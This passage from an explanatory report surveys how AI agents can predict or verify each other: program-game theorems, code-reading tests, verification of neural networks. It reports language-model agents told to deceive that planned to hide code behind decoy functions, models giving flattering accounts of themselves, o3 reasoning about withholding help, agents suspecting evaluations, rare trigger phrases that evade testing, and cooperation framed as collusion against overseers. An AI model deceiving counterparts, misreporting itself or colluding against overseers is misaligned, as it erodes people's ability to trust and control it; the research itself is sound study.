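3. Suppose she switches to it. Bob's program receives the same belief as before, so it still plays b. Bob hasn't changed his program, so Alice's new one receives the same belief as the old one and plays a*.
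4. The original programs were in equilibrium, so this switch can't raise Alice's score. Action a must therefore already have been a best response to b. The same argument applies to Bob, so a and b are an equilibrium of the original game.
5. Conversely, take any pure equilibrium of the original game and let each player submit a program that always plays its part. Neither program reacts to anything, so neither player can gain by switching.

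In the Prisoner's Dilemma, this leaves only mutual defection, even if just one player has undetectable deviations. If only Bob has them, he still defects in every pure equilibrium, by steps 1 to 4. Alice won't accept −1 when she can secure at least 0 by always defecting, so she defects too. One-way inspection could help in the trust game only because Bob's robot was the only party tempted to cheat.

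The theorem applies only if every program looks the same to the observer as another program that acts differently. With two actions, each group of programs that look alike must therefore contain at least two. If the observer can sort eight programs into five or more groups, at least one group contains only one program and the theorem no longer applies, although cooperation still isn't guaranteed.

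Duclaux and colleagues compare their result to the economist Bengt Holmström's 1979 principle that an extra signal improves an employment contract only if it adds information about what the employee did. Likewise, a counterparty may know a lot about an agent, such as its size, developer and scores on a thousand tests, and still have no reason to cooperate.

Black-box testing on a published list of questions is weak because Bob can change how his program acts on any question outside the list. A longer list helps Alice only if it includes the question that decides the deal.

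Secret tests are better, but a targeted deviation is still hard to catch. Suppose Alice tests a random share of all possible questions, and Bob knows which question will decide the deal. She catches his deviation only if she tests that question. The calculation is the same as for the leaking boardroom, so she would have to test at least a third of all possible questions to deter him. If there are a million, that is more than 333,000 tests. Alice needs far fewer if Bob can't tell which question will matter, because he then has to defect on many questions.

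Knowing that two agents come from the same model family may not be enough, for the same reason. If Bob can make a model from that family cooperate or defect by changing its private instructions, Alice can't tell from the family name which he chose. Oesterheld and colleagues conjecture that agents could cooperate if they knew that similar learning procedures had produced them. The theorem suggests that this would work only if the procedure limits what an agent does in the deal itself.

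### Eight programs and a threshold

Duclaux and colleagues measured how much cooperation the eight programs from their population simulations could sustain with partial information about the other agent. The programs are DUPOC, CUPOD, CooperateBot, DefectBot and four that simulate how their opponent treats others.

The tests used two families of signals. In the behavioral family, the distance between two programs is the number of opponents in the library against which they act differently. For example, DefectBot and a program called OBot act differently only against CooperateBot, so their distance is 1. In the syntactic family, the distance depends on the number of edits needed to turn one program's code structure into the other's, relative to the size of the larger program. In both families, a belief assigns more probability to programs closer to the actual opponent, and a parameter controls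 how quickly the probability falls with distance. If the probability halves with each unit of behavioral distance, a program facing DefectBot assigns about 58% to DefectBot and 29% to OBot.

To compare the two families, Duclaux and colleagues define the transparency level as the share of uncertainty about the opponent's identity that the signal removes on average. Eight equally likely programs carry 3 bits of uncertainty, so a level of 0.5 leaves 1.5 bits. They tested transparency levels from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.01 at each of nine caution levels. For each combination, they computed the equilibria and repeated the population simulations.

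The table shows the lowest transparency level at which full cooperation was an equilibrium. The last column gives the uncertainty left at the behavioral threshold as an equivalent number of equally likely programs.

| Caution | Behavioral threshold | Syntactic threshold | Programs still in doubt (behavioral) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.14 | 0.07 | 6.0 |
| 0.6 | 0.29 | 0.20 | 4.4 |
| 0.7 | 0.44 | 0.37 | 3.2 |
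| 0.8 | 0.48 | 0.57 | 2.9 |
| 0.9 | 0.66 | 0.79 | 2.0 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.0 |

The change at each threshold is abrupt. At caution 0.8 in the behavioral family, every equilibrium at transparency 0.47 is mutual defection. At 0.48, a fully cooperative equilibrium appears and every simulated population reaches it. Below the thresholds, populations end in mutual defection except in three narrow ranges in the behavioral family, such as transparency 0.13 to 0.15 at caution 0.8, where populations cycle without settling and both programs cooperate in about a fifth of matches. Part of the abruptness comes from the model, in which each program either cooperates or defects and a tiny change in its belief can switch it from one to the other.

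At caution 1, a program cooperates only if it would cooperate with every candidate that its belief allows. If any doubt remains, those candidates include DefectBot, so full cooperation requires full transparency.

The two families also show that the kind of information matters as well as the amount. Information about code sustains cooperation at lower transparency levels than information about behavior when programs are less cautious, but at higher levels when they are more cautious. Two signals can reduce uncertainty by the same amount while only one of them distinguishes the programs that need to be told apart.

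At full transparency, Duclaux and colleagues found three groups of equilibria. In the first, both programs always cooperate and each player scores 2. In the second, both programs always defect and each player scores 0. The third contains a single equilibrium, in which both programs cooperate in 11 of 18 matches and each player averages 1.5. In every fully cooperative equilibrium, both players choose DUPOC at least a ninth of the time.

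Many of the other agents can therefore be naive. For example, each player can submit CooperateBot two thirds of the time and DUPOC one third. A player who switches to DefectBot earns 3 against CooperateBot and 0 against DUPOC, which averages exactly 2, so the switch gains nothing. If the others submitted CooperateBot any more often, switching would raise the player's average earnings.

### What the thresholds depend on

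These thresholds come from one game and eight hand-picked programs, all using the same rule for acting on beliefs. Duclaux and colleagues treat cooperation between AI agents mainly as possible collusion against their overseers, and they don't claim that more transparency always increases cooperation in other games. More transparency can expose a deviation that would have gone unnoticed, but it also changes the input that every program receives and so may change what the programs do.

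The results also depend on the open question of whether a short proof can show that a proof search failed. The table assumes that such proofs don't fit within the programs' limits. If they do, full cooperation still appears at high transparency. But at the higher caution levels it also appears in some ranges of low transparency, with gaps in between, so there is no single threshold.

A further problem with the transparency scale is that the belief gives the highest probability to the right program at every level above zero, because in both families the actual opponent is at distance zero and the other seven programs are farther away. A program that picked the most likely candidate would be correct even at a transparency of 0.01. The programs in the experiment add up probabilities instead, so the thresholds show how much information is enough for that rule, and a smarter program could manage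 with less. This also means that the theorem on undetectable deviations doesn't explain the defection below the thresholds, since each of the eight programs produces a different belief.

Real signals would rarely be so easy to decode. A counterparty dealing with a language model would also need a list of the programs it might be facing and a probability for each. This is simple with eight programs, but a small change to a language model's weights or instructions creates another candidate, and some of those changes affect whether the model cooperates.

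## Language models that read each other's programs

A counterparty could also read an agent's code the way a programmer does, without proving anything about it or running it. For a long time, programs were bad at this. *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game* (Glass, 2026) describes a 2013 tournament in which programs received their opponents' source code, and the top three finishers ignored it and played at random. Large language models, which learn from text and code, are much better at it.

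### Predicting cooperation from source code

Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, used a test called SPARC to measure how well language models predict a program's behavior from its code. They took 239 programs for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, averaging 76 lines each, from a public library called Axelrod. A language model read each program and predicted whether it would cooperate in all ten rounds against an opponent that always cooperates. They checked the predictions by playing out the ten rounds.

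A program's name or comments can reveal its strategy, so the study also included two disguised versions of each program. The masked version omits comments and replaces the names of classes (the units that organize the code) with meaningless labels. The obfuscated version also replaces the names of functions and variables. Both versions keep the program's logic. About 2% of the obfuscated programs still contained a trace of the strategy's name.

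| Model | Masked, direct answer | Masked, step by step | Obfuscated, direct answer | Obfuscated, step by step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small | 47.3% | 80.1% | 41.5% | 73.9% |
| GPT-4o Mini | 46.5% | 78.4% | 46.5% | 72.2% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 77.2% | 87.6% | 72.2% | 81.7% |
| GPT-4.1 | 78.8% | 85.1% | 78.0% | 83.8% |
| o4-mini | 88.0% | – | 84.2% | – |

The model had to reply yes or no at once for a direct answer, and wrote out its reasoning first for a step-by-step answer. o4-mini reasons before every answer, so it has only one score for each version. Weaker models gained the most from writing out their reasoning, and disguising the names made fairly little difference.

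These scores are hard to judge without knowing how many of the 239 programs cooperate. If 70% do, a model that always answered yes would score 70%. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner's summary of the data set gives the programs' lengths and how many use chance, but not how many cooperate. A model that nearly always gives the same answer scores close to the share of programs for which that answer is correct, which may be why some direct answers did worse than a coin toss.

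The models were significantly less accurate on the 85 programs that use chance. Some of these errors are unavoidable, because even a perfect reader would sometimes be wrong about a single match. For example, a program that defects at random in 10% of rounds has about a 35% chance of cooperating ten times in a row.

An accuracy of 88% would be enough to deter defection if the errors were random. Suppose that Bob's program cooperates whenever a language model judges Alice's program to be cooperative, and that the model classifies both cooperators and defectors correctly 88% of the time. With the standard payoffs, Alice earns 1.64 on average by submitting a cooperator and 0.36 by submitting a defector. Cooperating is at least as good for her as defecting whenever the accuracy is two thirds or more.

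But if Alice has a copy of Bob's model, she can write many defecting programs and submit one that the model misjudges. If each has an independent 12% chance of fooling it, 20 attempts give her about a 92% chance of finding at least one that works. The Axelrod programs weren't written to fool a language model, so SPARC doesn't measure how well models read code designed to mislead them.

The question in SPARC is also easier than the one a counterparty faces. An opponent that always cooperates doesn't read anyone's code, so the test avoids the circular reasoning that makes two FairBots hard to analyze. The test also gives tit for tat and CooperateBot the same label, although only tit for tat punishes defection. If a program has no randomness, running it for ten rounds takes little compute and always gives the right answer. Reading the code is more useful when the counterparty can't run the program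 on the input the program will actually receive.

### Games between models that write programs

Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner then had language models write programs and play them against each other. In each run, two agents built on Kimi K2 played ten rounds. In every round, each agent wrote a plan in English and turned it into a short Python program, and the two programs played a game of ten moves. Before writing, each agent saw the results so far and its opponent's code from the previous round. While playing, each program also received the opponent's current code.

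The agents played the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma and the Coin Game, with ten runs for each pairing. In the Coin Game, a red player and a blue player move around a small grid and pick up red and blue coins. Every coin earns 1 point, but taking a coin of the other player's color also takes 2 points from that player. Players cooperate by collecting only coins of their own color.

Each agent had one of three instructions. Selfish agents had to maximize their score. Cooperative agents had to maximize it without deceiving or harming the opponent, though they could defend themselves. Deceptive agents could mislead the opponent where it helped, and their instructions included a reminder that the opponent would read their code.

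Another language model, GPT-4o, classified the resulting programs. Cooperative agents mostly wrote defenses against the opponent's previous program, and sometimes copied parts of it. Deceptive agents attempted exploitation most often and were the only ones to use feints regularly. Selfish agents mixed exploitation with defense.

The deceptive agents did not substantially outscore their opponents in either game. In general, all three types of agent scored best against cooperative agents, which lost a moderate amount to selfish and deceptive opponents.

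Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner print one deceptive agent's plan and program in full. The agent had noticed that its selfish opponent in the Coin Game moved predictably, so it planned to simulate the opponent's next move and pick the best reply. It also planned to hide the simulation with a decoy function and a misleading comment. The finished program contains neither, so the simulation is visible in the code. A reader could work out what the program does from the code alone, but would need the plan to know that the agent had meant to hide it.

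The programs analyzed their opponents' code most in the first round and much less afterwards. The programs also became simpler in the Prisoner's Dilemma, as the agents settled on variants of tit for tat. The agents still reacted to each other between rounds. GPT-4o judged that only 9.9% of the later programs had no clear link to the opponent's previous program.

The experiment therefore differs from a program game. The language model can understand code, but it is given only the previous round's program, which the opponent may since have replaced. Although the Python program can read the current code, it has only basic text-processing tools and can't consult a language model. Tit for tat also works without access to code, and the experiment had no comparison group without that access, so it can't show how much of the cooperation came from transparency.

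A smaller experiment with DeepSeek-V3 has a similar problem. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner asked pairs of agents to write programs that cooperate with similar programs, without letting the agents coordinate. Over ten matches of 20 rounds, the programs cooperated in 85.5% of their moves, and in 305 of the 306 cases that followed mutual cooperation. The programs were far more tolerant than CliqueBot. But the researchers also advised the agents to cooperate at first and fall back on a strategy such as tit for tat, which could produce much of the same result. They also suggested counting the words "cooperate" and "defect" in the opponent's code, but an opponent can easily manipulate that count.

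### Which instructions survive

To find out which type of agent would last, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner simulated populations of the three types, using the average scores from matches between them. A type's share of the population grew at a rate equal to its average score minus the population's average.

Every population in the Coin Game ended up entirely selfish. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, both cooperative and deceptive populations could be stable, and the starting mix determined which one emerged. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner suggest that cooperation did better in the Prisoner's Dilemma because tit for tat is simple to write, whereas a program for the Coin Game has to reason about space and time.

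The paper describes these outcomes as approximate program equilibria, but the simulation compares only three instructions given to one model, not all the programs a player could submit.

In *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving*, Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2025) search for better replies more systematically. A language model reads the opponent's program, writes a reply and revises it using its score and the results of automatic tests for errors. The agents then take turns improving their programs. Lin and colleagues report success in several coordination games and in a task where agents gather food together. The players' interests largely align in these games, so the results are little evidence of how the method would handle an opponent that gains from cheating.

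Newer models still need some mechanism of this kind to cooperate. Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found in *CoopEval* that recent models consistently defect in dilemmas they play only once, whether or not they reason first. *CoopEval* compares repeated play, reputation, mediators that decide on the players' behalf, and contracts that attach payments to outcomes. Contracts and mediators worked best among capable models. Repeated play worked much less well when agents' partners kept changing, which is a problem for any cooperation that relies on tit for tat.

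### Transparent agents that learn by trial and error

Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner cite an experiment in Hutter's *Learning in two-player games between transparent opponents* (2020) as showing that transparent learning agents don't converge on cooperation. The results were actually mixed. Cooperation depended on whether the agents took each other's learning into account.

Hutter's agents are much simpler than language models. Each has a few adjustable probabilities, such as how often it predicts its opponent before acting and how often it cooperates after predicting cooperation. Like GroundedFairBot, it must sometimes act without a prediction, here at least 0.1% of the time. The agents play the same Prisoner's Dilemma repeatedly and adjust their probabilities after each game. Mutual cooperation earns each agent 30 and mutual defection 10.

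A naive learner changes its probabilities in whatever direction would raise its own payoff if the opponent stayed the same. Two naive learners end up always defecting, even though they can predict each other perfectly. When Hutter started them close to GroundedFairBot, they cooperated at first, but this began to break down after a few hundred steps:

1. Each agent occasionally defects by chance, and the other's prediction of this can set off retaliation.
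2. Each agent can avoid some of this retaliation by cooperating whatever it predicts, so both learn to rely less on their predictions.
3. An agent that ignores its predictions no longer punishes defection, so the other learns to defect.

An opponent-aware learner also considers how its own change will affect what the opponent learns next. Let θ_A and θ_B stand for the agents' adjustable numbers, and V_A and V_B for their average payoffs. A naive learner improves V_A(θ_A, θ_B), while an opponent-aware one improves:

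V_A(θ_A, θ_B + η × B's best direction of change)

η (eta) is the assumed size of the opponent's step. B's best direction depends on θ_A, so agent A can account for how punishing defection will teach B to cooperate. In 100 runs of 1,000 steps each, two such learners ended with average payoffs of about 29.2 and 28.7 out of a maximum of 30. Cooperation was most reliable when η was about three times the size of the opponent's actual steps.

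Opponent-aware learning did worse in the game of chicken, in which two drivers head toward each other and each wants the other to swerve. A learner could sometimes force its opponent to swerve by committing to going straight. When both learners tried this, they could crash, which is the worst outcome for each. Two agents that commit to incompatible demands can clash in a similar way.

These agents also had more information than a program game provides. Each agent had to know its opponent's payoffs and something about how the opponent learned, as well as what the opponent would currently do. Hutter calculated the agents' predictions exactly with a formula, which would be impossible for a language model.

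### Strategies written in plain language

Cooper and colleagues note that programs could be prompts as well as computer code. A prompt is a set of instructions that a person writes and a language model carries out. Two agents could then show each other their prompts.

Glass tested a version of this in 2026. Each player submitted a short document in English describing how it would divide a sum of 60. In each round one player, the dictator, considered the other player's document and then either shared the money equally or took it all. Claude Opus 4.6 read both documents and decided what the dictator's strategy required. Nine strategies played both roles against each other and against copies of themselves. The table shows five.

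| Strategy | Rule for the dictator | Total score |
|---|---|---|
| Mirror | Share if the other player would share with you | 59.1 |
| Cooperation coalition | Share with cooperators, except those that are too generous to defectors | 59.0 |
| Chivalry | Treat the other player as it would treat someone who always shares | 57.7 |
| Generous | Always share | 48.1 |
| Selfish | Always take | 40.4 |

Conditional strategies do well partly because being shared with is worth about five times what sharing costs, compared with three times in the standard Prisoner's Dilemma. This ratio follows from Glass's assumption that each extra dollar is worth less than the last. Everyone submitting Selfish is still an equilibrium.

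When two Mirrors meet, mutual sharing and mutual taking both fit their rule. Löb's theorem determines the outcome in the equivalent case for FairBots, but here it depends on the language model that interprets the documents, and the result was mutual sharing. Glass describes this as a feature of the tournament rather than of the strategy, so Mirror's success depends on which model interprets the documents.

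GPT-5.6 Sol made the same decision as Claude Opus 4.6 in 79 of the 81 cases, and Claude Fable 5 did so in 78. The disagreements were over borderline questions, such as whether a strategy counts as too generous to defectors. In eight cases, Claude Fable 5's safety filters flagged a harmless document as a cybersecurity risk and blocked it, so another model had to process it. An agent that relies on a language model to read its counterparty's program may therefore sometimes get no answer.

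Mirror and Chivalry both require predicting what the other player would do, and in Glass's results all 18 of their decisions match what the other player then did. But the same model made the predictions and carried out the strategies, so it would tend to read an ambiguous phrase the same way both times. Two agents built on different models wouldn't have this advantage. An agent's behavior also depends on both its prompt and the model that interprets it, so a counterparty that sees only the prompt is missing part of the program.

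Agents may also cooperate because they know they are alike. *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (2026) reports that signals of similarity can lead language models to cooperate. The score in the previous section provides this kind of partial information.

### Predicting the model that wrote the program

In the experiments with code, the submitted program is transparent but the model that wrote it isn't. This doesn't matter in a single deal where the program alone determines the agent's actions, because a cooperative program will cooperate regardless of the model's goals. But if the model can replace the program before the next deal, or acts directly instead of through a program, the counterparty has to predict the model itself.

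An agent could start by asking the other model what it would do. *Strangers to Themselves* (Blandfort and Pawar, 2026) tested such answers on nine sets of behavior, including giving in to pushback, lying under pressure and breaking rules during a task. Blandfort and Pawar measured how often 12 models behaved this way in different situations and compared the results with various predictions. In the table, a correlation of 1 means the predictions track the differences between situations perfectly, and 0 means they don't track them at all.

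| Basis for the prediction | Model predicting itself | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| A description of the situation | 0.04 | 0.16 when the question is about AI agents in general |
| The model's record in other situations | 0.19 | 0.28 when another model, Claude Sonnet 4, reads the record |
| The exact test questions | 0.24 | 0.28 when the question is about AI agents in general |
| The measured behavior of the other models | – | 0.53 |

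A model's account of itself was mostly a theory of how AI assistants behave. The account was also flattering, because models estimated rates of harmful behavior about 15 percentage points lower for themselves than for AI agents in general. Larger models were better at predicting how AI assistants behave, but not at identifying how their own behavior differed. Training a model on a record of its own behavior helped it predict that behavior, but also changed how it behaved.

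A counterparty predicts an agent's behavior better by looking at how other models behave, but this fails where models differ most. On a test of whether agents break policy rules, nearly all of the measurable variation was specific to the model, and a model's behavior had a correlation of −0.09 with the average behavior of other models. An agent's conduct in a negotiation may well be as specific to that agent.

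Blandfort and Pawar also ran each model on newly written scenarios that resembled the real tests. The correlation averaged only 0.14, although it reached 0.56 for serious misconduct by agents. A similar input therefore seems to be a poor substitute for the one the agent will actually face.

There is some evidence that outsiders will find stronger models easier to predict. In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026), an observer uses some of a model's answers, such as its probability estimates, to predict its decisions in related tasks, such as bets at given odds. More capable models were more consistent across settings, so the observer needed less information about each one. None of the models had a reason to mislead the observer.

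### Written reasoning as evidence

Many language models write out their reasoning before they act, and a counterparty that could read it might learn what the model intends. *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (2026) examined 8,807 private thoughts that agents wrote during a task in which they could help others without any loss to themselves. OpenAI's o3 reasoned explicitly about withholding help in 39.3% of its thoughts, while Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 never did. In one thought, o3 planned to wait for replies before sending anything, so that it could keep what it needed.

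These thoughts were private, so the agents had no strategic reason to hide their intentions in them. An agent that knows its counterparty will read its reasoning does have a reason to hide its intentions, as the deceptive agents in the Coin Game had a reason to disguise their code.

A model's reasoning can also leave out what drives its decision, even when nobody is trying to deceive. *Identity, Incentives, and Cooperative Behavior for AI* (2026) compared what models did with the reasons they gave. GLM 5.3, whose full reasoning is available, treated one kind of counterparty noticeably differently than other models did, but its reasoning didn't clearly attribute this to the relevant fact about that counterparty. The study recommends inferring a model's preferences from its choices as well as its reasoning.

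Outsiders often can't see the full reasoning anyway. For the closed models in the study, the providers returned at most a summary, and these summaries revealed less about how the models' reasons varied. In the full reasoning, models quite often wrote that they might be in an evaluation, which matters for any method based on testing.

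## The computing cost of predicting a neural network agent

Suppose Bob gives Alice all the weights of the model behind his agent, so that she doesn't have to rely on the model's account of itself. In a short post on the forum LessWrong, Marcellino doubts that she could then reason about the agent the way proof-based programs reason about each other. An advanced AI's "source code" will probably be a neural network, and proving anything useful about it may take far too much computation. One reply questions whether much more advanced systems will still be neural networks, but Marcellino's objection at least applies to today's agents.

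How much Alice can predict depends on whether she wants to know what the agent will do on an input she already has, how it will behave on every possible input, or what its actions will lead to in a world with other agents.

### One action on a known input

Alice can predict a single action by running Bob's model. Language models process text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Many large models use only some of their parameters, called the active parameters, for each token. Suppose Bob's model has about 49 billion active parameters. Each requires roughly one multiplication and one addition per token, so a token takes about 10¹¹ operations. If the agent processes a million tokens before it acts, the run takes about 10¹⁷ operations. This estimate leaves out the computation for relating each token to earlier ones, which can add a lot in long runs.

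A modern AI chip can do around 10¹⁵ operations per second, so at full speed the run would take 100 seconds. In practice it takes much longer, because the model generates tokens one at a time, each depending on the ones before it. At 100 tokens per second, generating a million tokens takes almost three hours, and adding chips doesn't help much. Alice has to do about as much computation as Bob's agent does, and she has to finish before it acts.

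Her copy also needs the same input, including the agent's instructions, its memory and the results from its tools. If the model picks tokens at random, she needs the same random numbers too.

The same input can give different outputs on different machines, because chips and software round numbers differently. In a language model, one different token can change all the text that follows. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, describe how rounding differences affect an annual contest for programs that prove facts about neural networks. The organizers rerun each disputed input in one fixed software version, but warn that borderline results could still change with the details of the computation.

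### Conduct over many inputs

Alice often won't know the exact input in advance, but she can test the agent on inputs like the ones it will receive. If the agent defects at rate p, the chance that it never defects in n independent runs is (1 − p)ⁿ. For a rate of one in a million and three million runs, this is about 5%. So if Alice sees no defections in three million runs, she can say with 95% confidence that the rate is below about one in a million. In general, n runs without a defection rule out rates above about 3/n at the same confidence level.

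| Defection rate to rule out | Clean runs needed | Operations | Time on one chip at full speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 300 | 3 × 10¹⁹ | 8 hours |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 3 × 10²⁰ | 3.5 days |
| 1 in 1 million | 3 million | 3 × 10²³ | 9.5 years |
| 1 in 1 billion | 3 billion | 3 × 10²⁶ | 9,500 years |

With a thousand chips, Alice could rule out a betrayal rate of one in a million in about three and a half days. By a common rule of thumb, training takes six operations per active parameter per token, so training this model on 15 trillion tokens would take about 4 × 10²⁴ operations. The test would take about 7% as many. A large company could run it once, but probably not for every deal or after every update. An agent that makes a million deals a day could still betray someone almost daily, because the test doesn't rule out rates slightly below one in a million.

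The bound also holds only for inputs drawn in the same way as the tests. Someone who wants the agent to defect will look for an input that causes it, however rare. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10⁴⁷ possible phrases of ten tokens. Three million runs of a million tokens each contain at most 3 × 10¹² of them. If one particular phrase triggers defection, Alice's tests will almost certainly miss it, and anyone who knows the phrase can make the agent defect every time.

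Alice can do better than random testing because she has the weights. She can calculate which small changes to an input would push the model closer to defecting, and follow them step by step. Finding an input that makes the model defect is conclusive, but the search can fail even when such an input exists. In general, hidden behavior can be infeasible to find even with full access to the weights.

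### What the actions lead to

Alice may care less about what Bob's agent does than about what happens as a result. She can predict the agent's action just by running it, including any forecast it makes along the way, whether or not that forecast is right. But to predict the consequences, she needs a correct forecast of her own.

Suppose the agent makes ten moves, each after 100,000 tokens of work, and the rest of the world can respond to each move in three ways. Computing one path through this tree takes the usual 10¹⁷ operations. To cover every path, Alice has to work out the agent's move in 1 + 3 + 9 + … + 3⁹ = 29,524 situations, which takes about 3 × 10²⁰ operations. With twenty moves, the total is about 1.7 × 10²⁵ operations.

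She also needs a model of the world to work out what the three responses are and how likely each one is. If the world contains four other agents of the same size and she has their weights, she can run all five, but every step then takes five times as much compute. Without those weights, she has to guess what the other four will do.

Alice can sample paths through the tree instead of computing every branch. By following 1,000 random paths, she can estimate the probability of any outcome to within about three percentage points, however many branches the tree has. With five agents and ten moves, this takes about 5 × 10²⁰ operations. However, 1,000 samples will usually miss a disaster that happens once in 100,000 cases, and taking more samples doesn't correct mistakes in the world model. Alice also has to define bad outcomes precisely enough for a program to recognize them. This is easy for "the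 payment didn't arrive" but hard for "the deal left me in a weaker position", so it is better for her to bargain over actions rather than outcomes where she can.

### What Rice's theorem rules out

Alice cannot have a general checker that correctly determines, for every program, whether it will ever defect. This follows from Rice's theorem, which the logician Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953. If a property depends only on what a program outputs for each input, and some programs have it while others lack it, then no algorithm can correctly decide for every program whether the program has that property.

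For defection, the argument is short:

1. Suppose that a checker could always tell whether a program ever defects.
2. Take any program M, and write a new program that runs M first and defects once M finishes.
3. The new program defects only if M finishes, so the checker's answer also reveals whether M finishes.
4. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can decide this for every program, so the checker can't exist.

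The theorem rules out only a checker that handles every program and always answers correctly. Alice can still prove that DefectBot defects, and she can use a checker that sometimes answers "don't know", as DUPOC in effect does when it finds no proof and defects. She can also find out whether a program defects within its first million steps on a given input by running it for that long. Most importantly, Bob can choose to build an agent whose behavior is easy to prove things about.

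A neural network that reads a limited amount of text and stores its numbers with limited precision also has finitely many possible inputs, so Alice could in principle try them all. But with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10⁴⁷⁰⁰ inputs of a thousand tokens, which is far too many to try in practice.

In *Transformer Encoder Satisfiability*, Sälzer, Alsmann and Lange (2024) study a version of this problem for transformers, the type of network behind most language models. They consider transformer encoders that read a sequence and output yes or no, and ask whether any input makes a given encoder output yes. No algorithm can always decide this for the idealized encoders that theorists usually study. An algorithm can decide it if the encoder's arithmetic has a fixed number of digits, but some cases are NEXPTIME-hard, which means that the worst-case time for any method grows faster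 than any fixed power of the problem's size. Language models that write text have a somewhat different design, but whether any message makes such an agent defect is the same kind of question.

### Why proofs about networks are hard

Such questions are already hard to answer for much simpler networks. Many networks use a unit called a ReLU, which outputs its input if that is positive and zero otherwise. A verifier is a program that takes a network, a range of inputs and a forbidden kind of output, and searches for either a proof that no input in the range produces that output or an input that does.

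For ReLU networks, this problem is NP-complete. A computer can quickly check a proposed solution, but nobody has found a method that solves every case quickly. Such a method would also give a fast way to solve thousands of other NP-complete problems.

Each ReLU in a network is either on or off. Once the state of every ReLU is specified, the network reduces to linear arithmetic, and standard methods can quickly determine whether a bad input fits those states. But there can be too many combinations of states to check one by one. A network with 300 ReLUs has up to 2³⁰⁰, or about 10⁹⁰.

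To see why no shortcut is likely to work every time, consider logic puzzles called 3-SAT. A puzzle has many true-or-false variables and a list of conditions, such as "x₁ is true, or x₂ is false, or x₃ is true", and the question is whether any assignment meets them all. This problem is NP-complete too, and a ReLU network can encode it:

1. Give each variable an input between 0 (false) and 1 (true).
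2. For the condition above, add the unit ReLU(x₂ − x₁ − x₃). With inputs of 0 and 1, it outputs 1 if the condition fails and 0 if it holds.
3. Let the network's first output be 1 minus the sum of all these units. It reaches 1 only if every condition holds.
4. For each variable, also compute x − ReLU(2x − 1), which is zero only when x is exactly 0 or 1. Let the second output be the sum of these.
5. Ask the verifier for an input that makes the first output at least 1 and the second output zero. Such an input exists only if the puzzle has a solution.

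A verifier that was fast on every ReLU network would therefore be fast on every 3-SAT puzzle. But this does not establish how hard a typical case is. The 2026 contest included 100 networks that encode random puzzles with up to 100 variables, and Ladner and colleagues report that four verifiers solved them all.

The best verifiers avoid checking every combination by first calculating a rough range for each unit, given the allowed inputs, and carrying these ranges through to the output. If the final range excludes the forbidden output, the proof is finished. Otherwise, they split the problem and try again.

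For example, let x be between 0 and 1, and let the output be ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − 0.5). The first unit lies between 0 and 1 and the second between 0 and 0.5, so bounding each unit separately only shows that the output is at most 1. To prove that the output never exceeds 0.6, the verifier splits the range at x = 0.5. When x is at most 0.5, the second unit is off, so the output is x, which is at most 0.5. When x is above 0.5, both units are on, so the output is x − (x − 0.5) = 0.5. This proof needs only one split, but hard cases can need an enormous number.

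### The networks that verifiers can handle

Each verifier in the 2026 contest ran on one rented machine, with a total time limit of about six hours for most sets of problems. The table shows the best result from a single tool, except for the vision transformers, where it shows the result of the overall winner, α,β-CROWN. A tool solves a problem by proving the claim or finding an input that refutes it.

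| Network | Parameters | Range of inputs for each claim | Solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety checks for control systems | 1,000–4,000 | Every state within the system's bounds | 12 of 12 |
| Sentence filters for chatbots | 4,000 | A region around rewordings of one sentence | 1,080 of 1,080 |
| Collision warnings for aircraft | 13,000 | Ranges of aircraft positions and speeds | 186 of 186 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | Slight changes to one image | 123 of 200 |
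| Image classifiers (CIFAR-100) | 2.5–3.8 million | Slight changes to one image | 160 of 200 |
| Image classifier (VGG-16) | 138 million | Changes to one or more pixels of one image | 18 of 18 |

The largest network in the table has about 1/355 as many parameters as Bob's 49 billion active ones. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) describes the 2025 contest, which included that network. That network isn't the limit of the field, and Ladner and colleagues cite newer work that aims at large GPT-style models.

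The difficulty depends on the range of inputs as well as the size of the network. Each of the 18 claims about VGG-16 covers one image and its close variants, so proving them all would establish nothing about other images. The claims that cover every state within a system's bounds concern networks tens of thousands of times smaller. Alice's question about Bob's agent involves both a huge network and a huge range of inputs. Transformers are also harder to verify than other networks of their size. The vision transformers in the contest are tiny, and the team that proposed them had already reduced the number of layers and replaced one standard component to make verification easier.

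Another tool, ACT, reported proofs for all 200 vision transformer problems. This result may be a real advance, but the people who proposed the problems had removed almost all those with known counterexamples, and they warn that false proofs may therefore go undetected. ACT also gave ten incorrect answers elsewhere in the contest.

Counterparties also have to consider bugs in the verifier. One set of problems contains counterexamples that its designers hid from the usual step-by-step search. α,β-CROWN found 45 counterexamples in this set and gave one incorrect answer, while a simple baseline tool that relies on that search found none. The organizers hope eventually to require a tool to provide a checkable proof whenever it claims that no counterexample exists. Bob could then give Alice a proof along with the network, as with proof-carrying code.

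Verifiers are becoming easier to build. Two people at Stony Brook University had Claude Code, an AI coding agent, write Vibecheck over two months, and the tool came second in the 2026 contest. The contest also introduced a format that can express claims about several networks at once, which a proof of mutual cooperation would need.

When a proof is infeasible, some tools offer a probabilistic guarantee instead. This approach works for larger networks, but it has the same limits as testing, because even rare failures may occur on the inputs that an adversary would choose.

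### How far interpretability helps

Interpretability researchers try to work out which computations inside a network produce its output. A finding about one input has limited use for Alice unless it also holds for inputs they didn't examine. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) tries to extend such findings to a small neighborhood around the input, and tests whether the same method can certify a model's final output.

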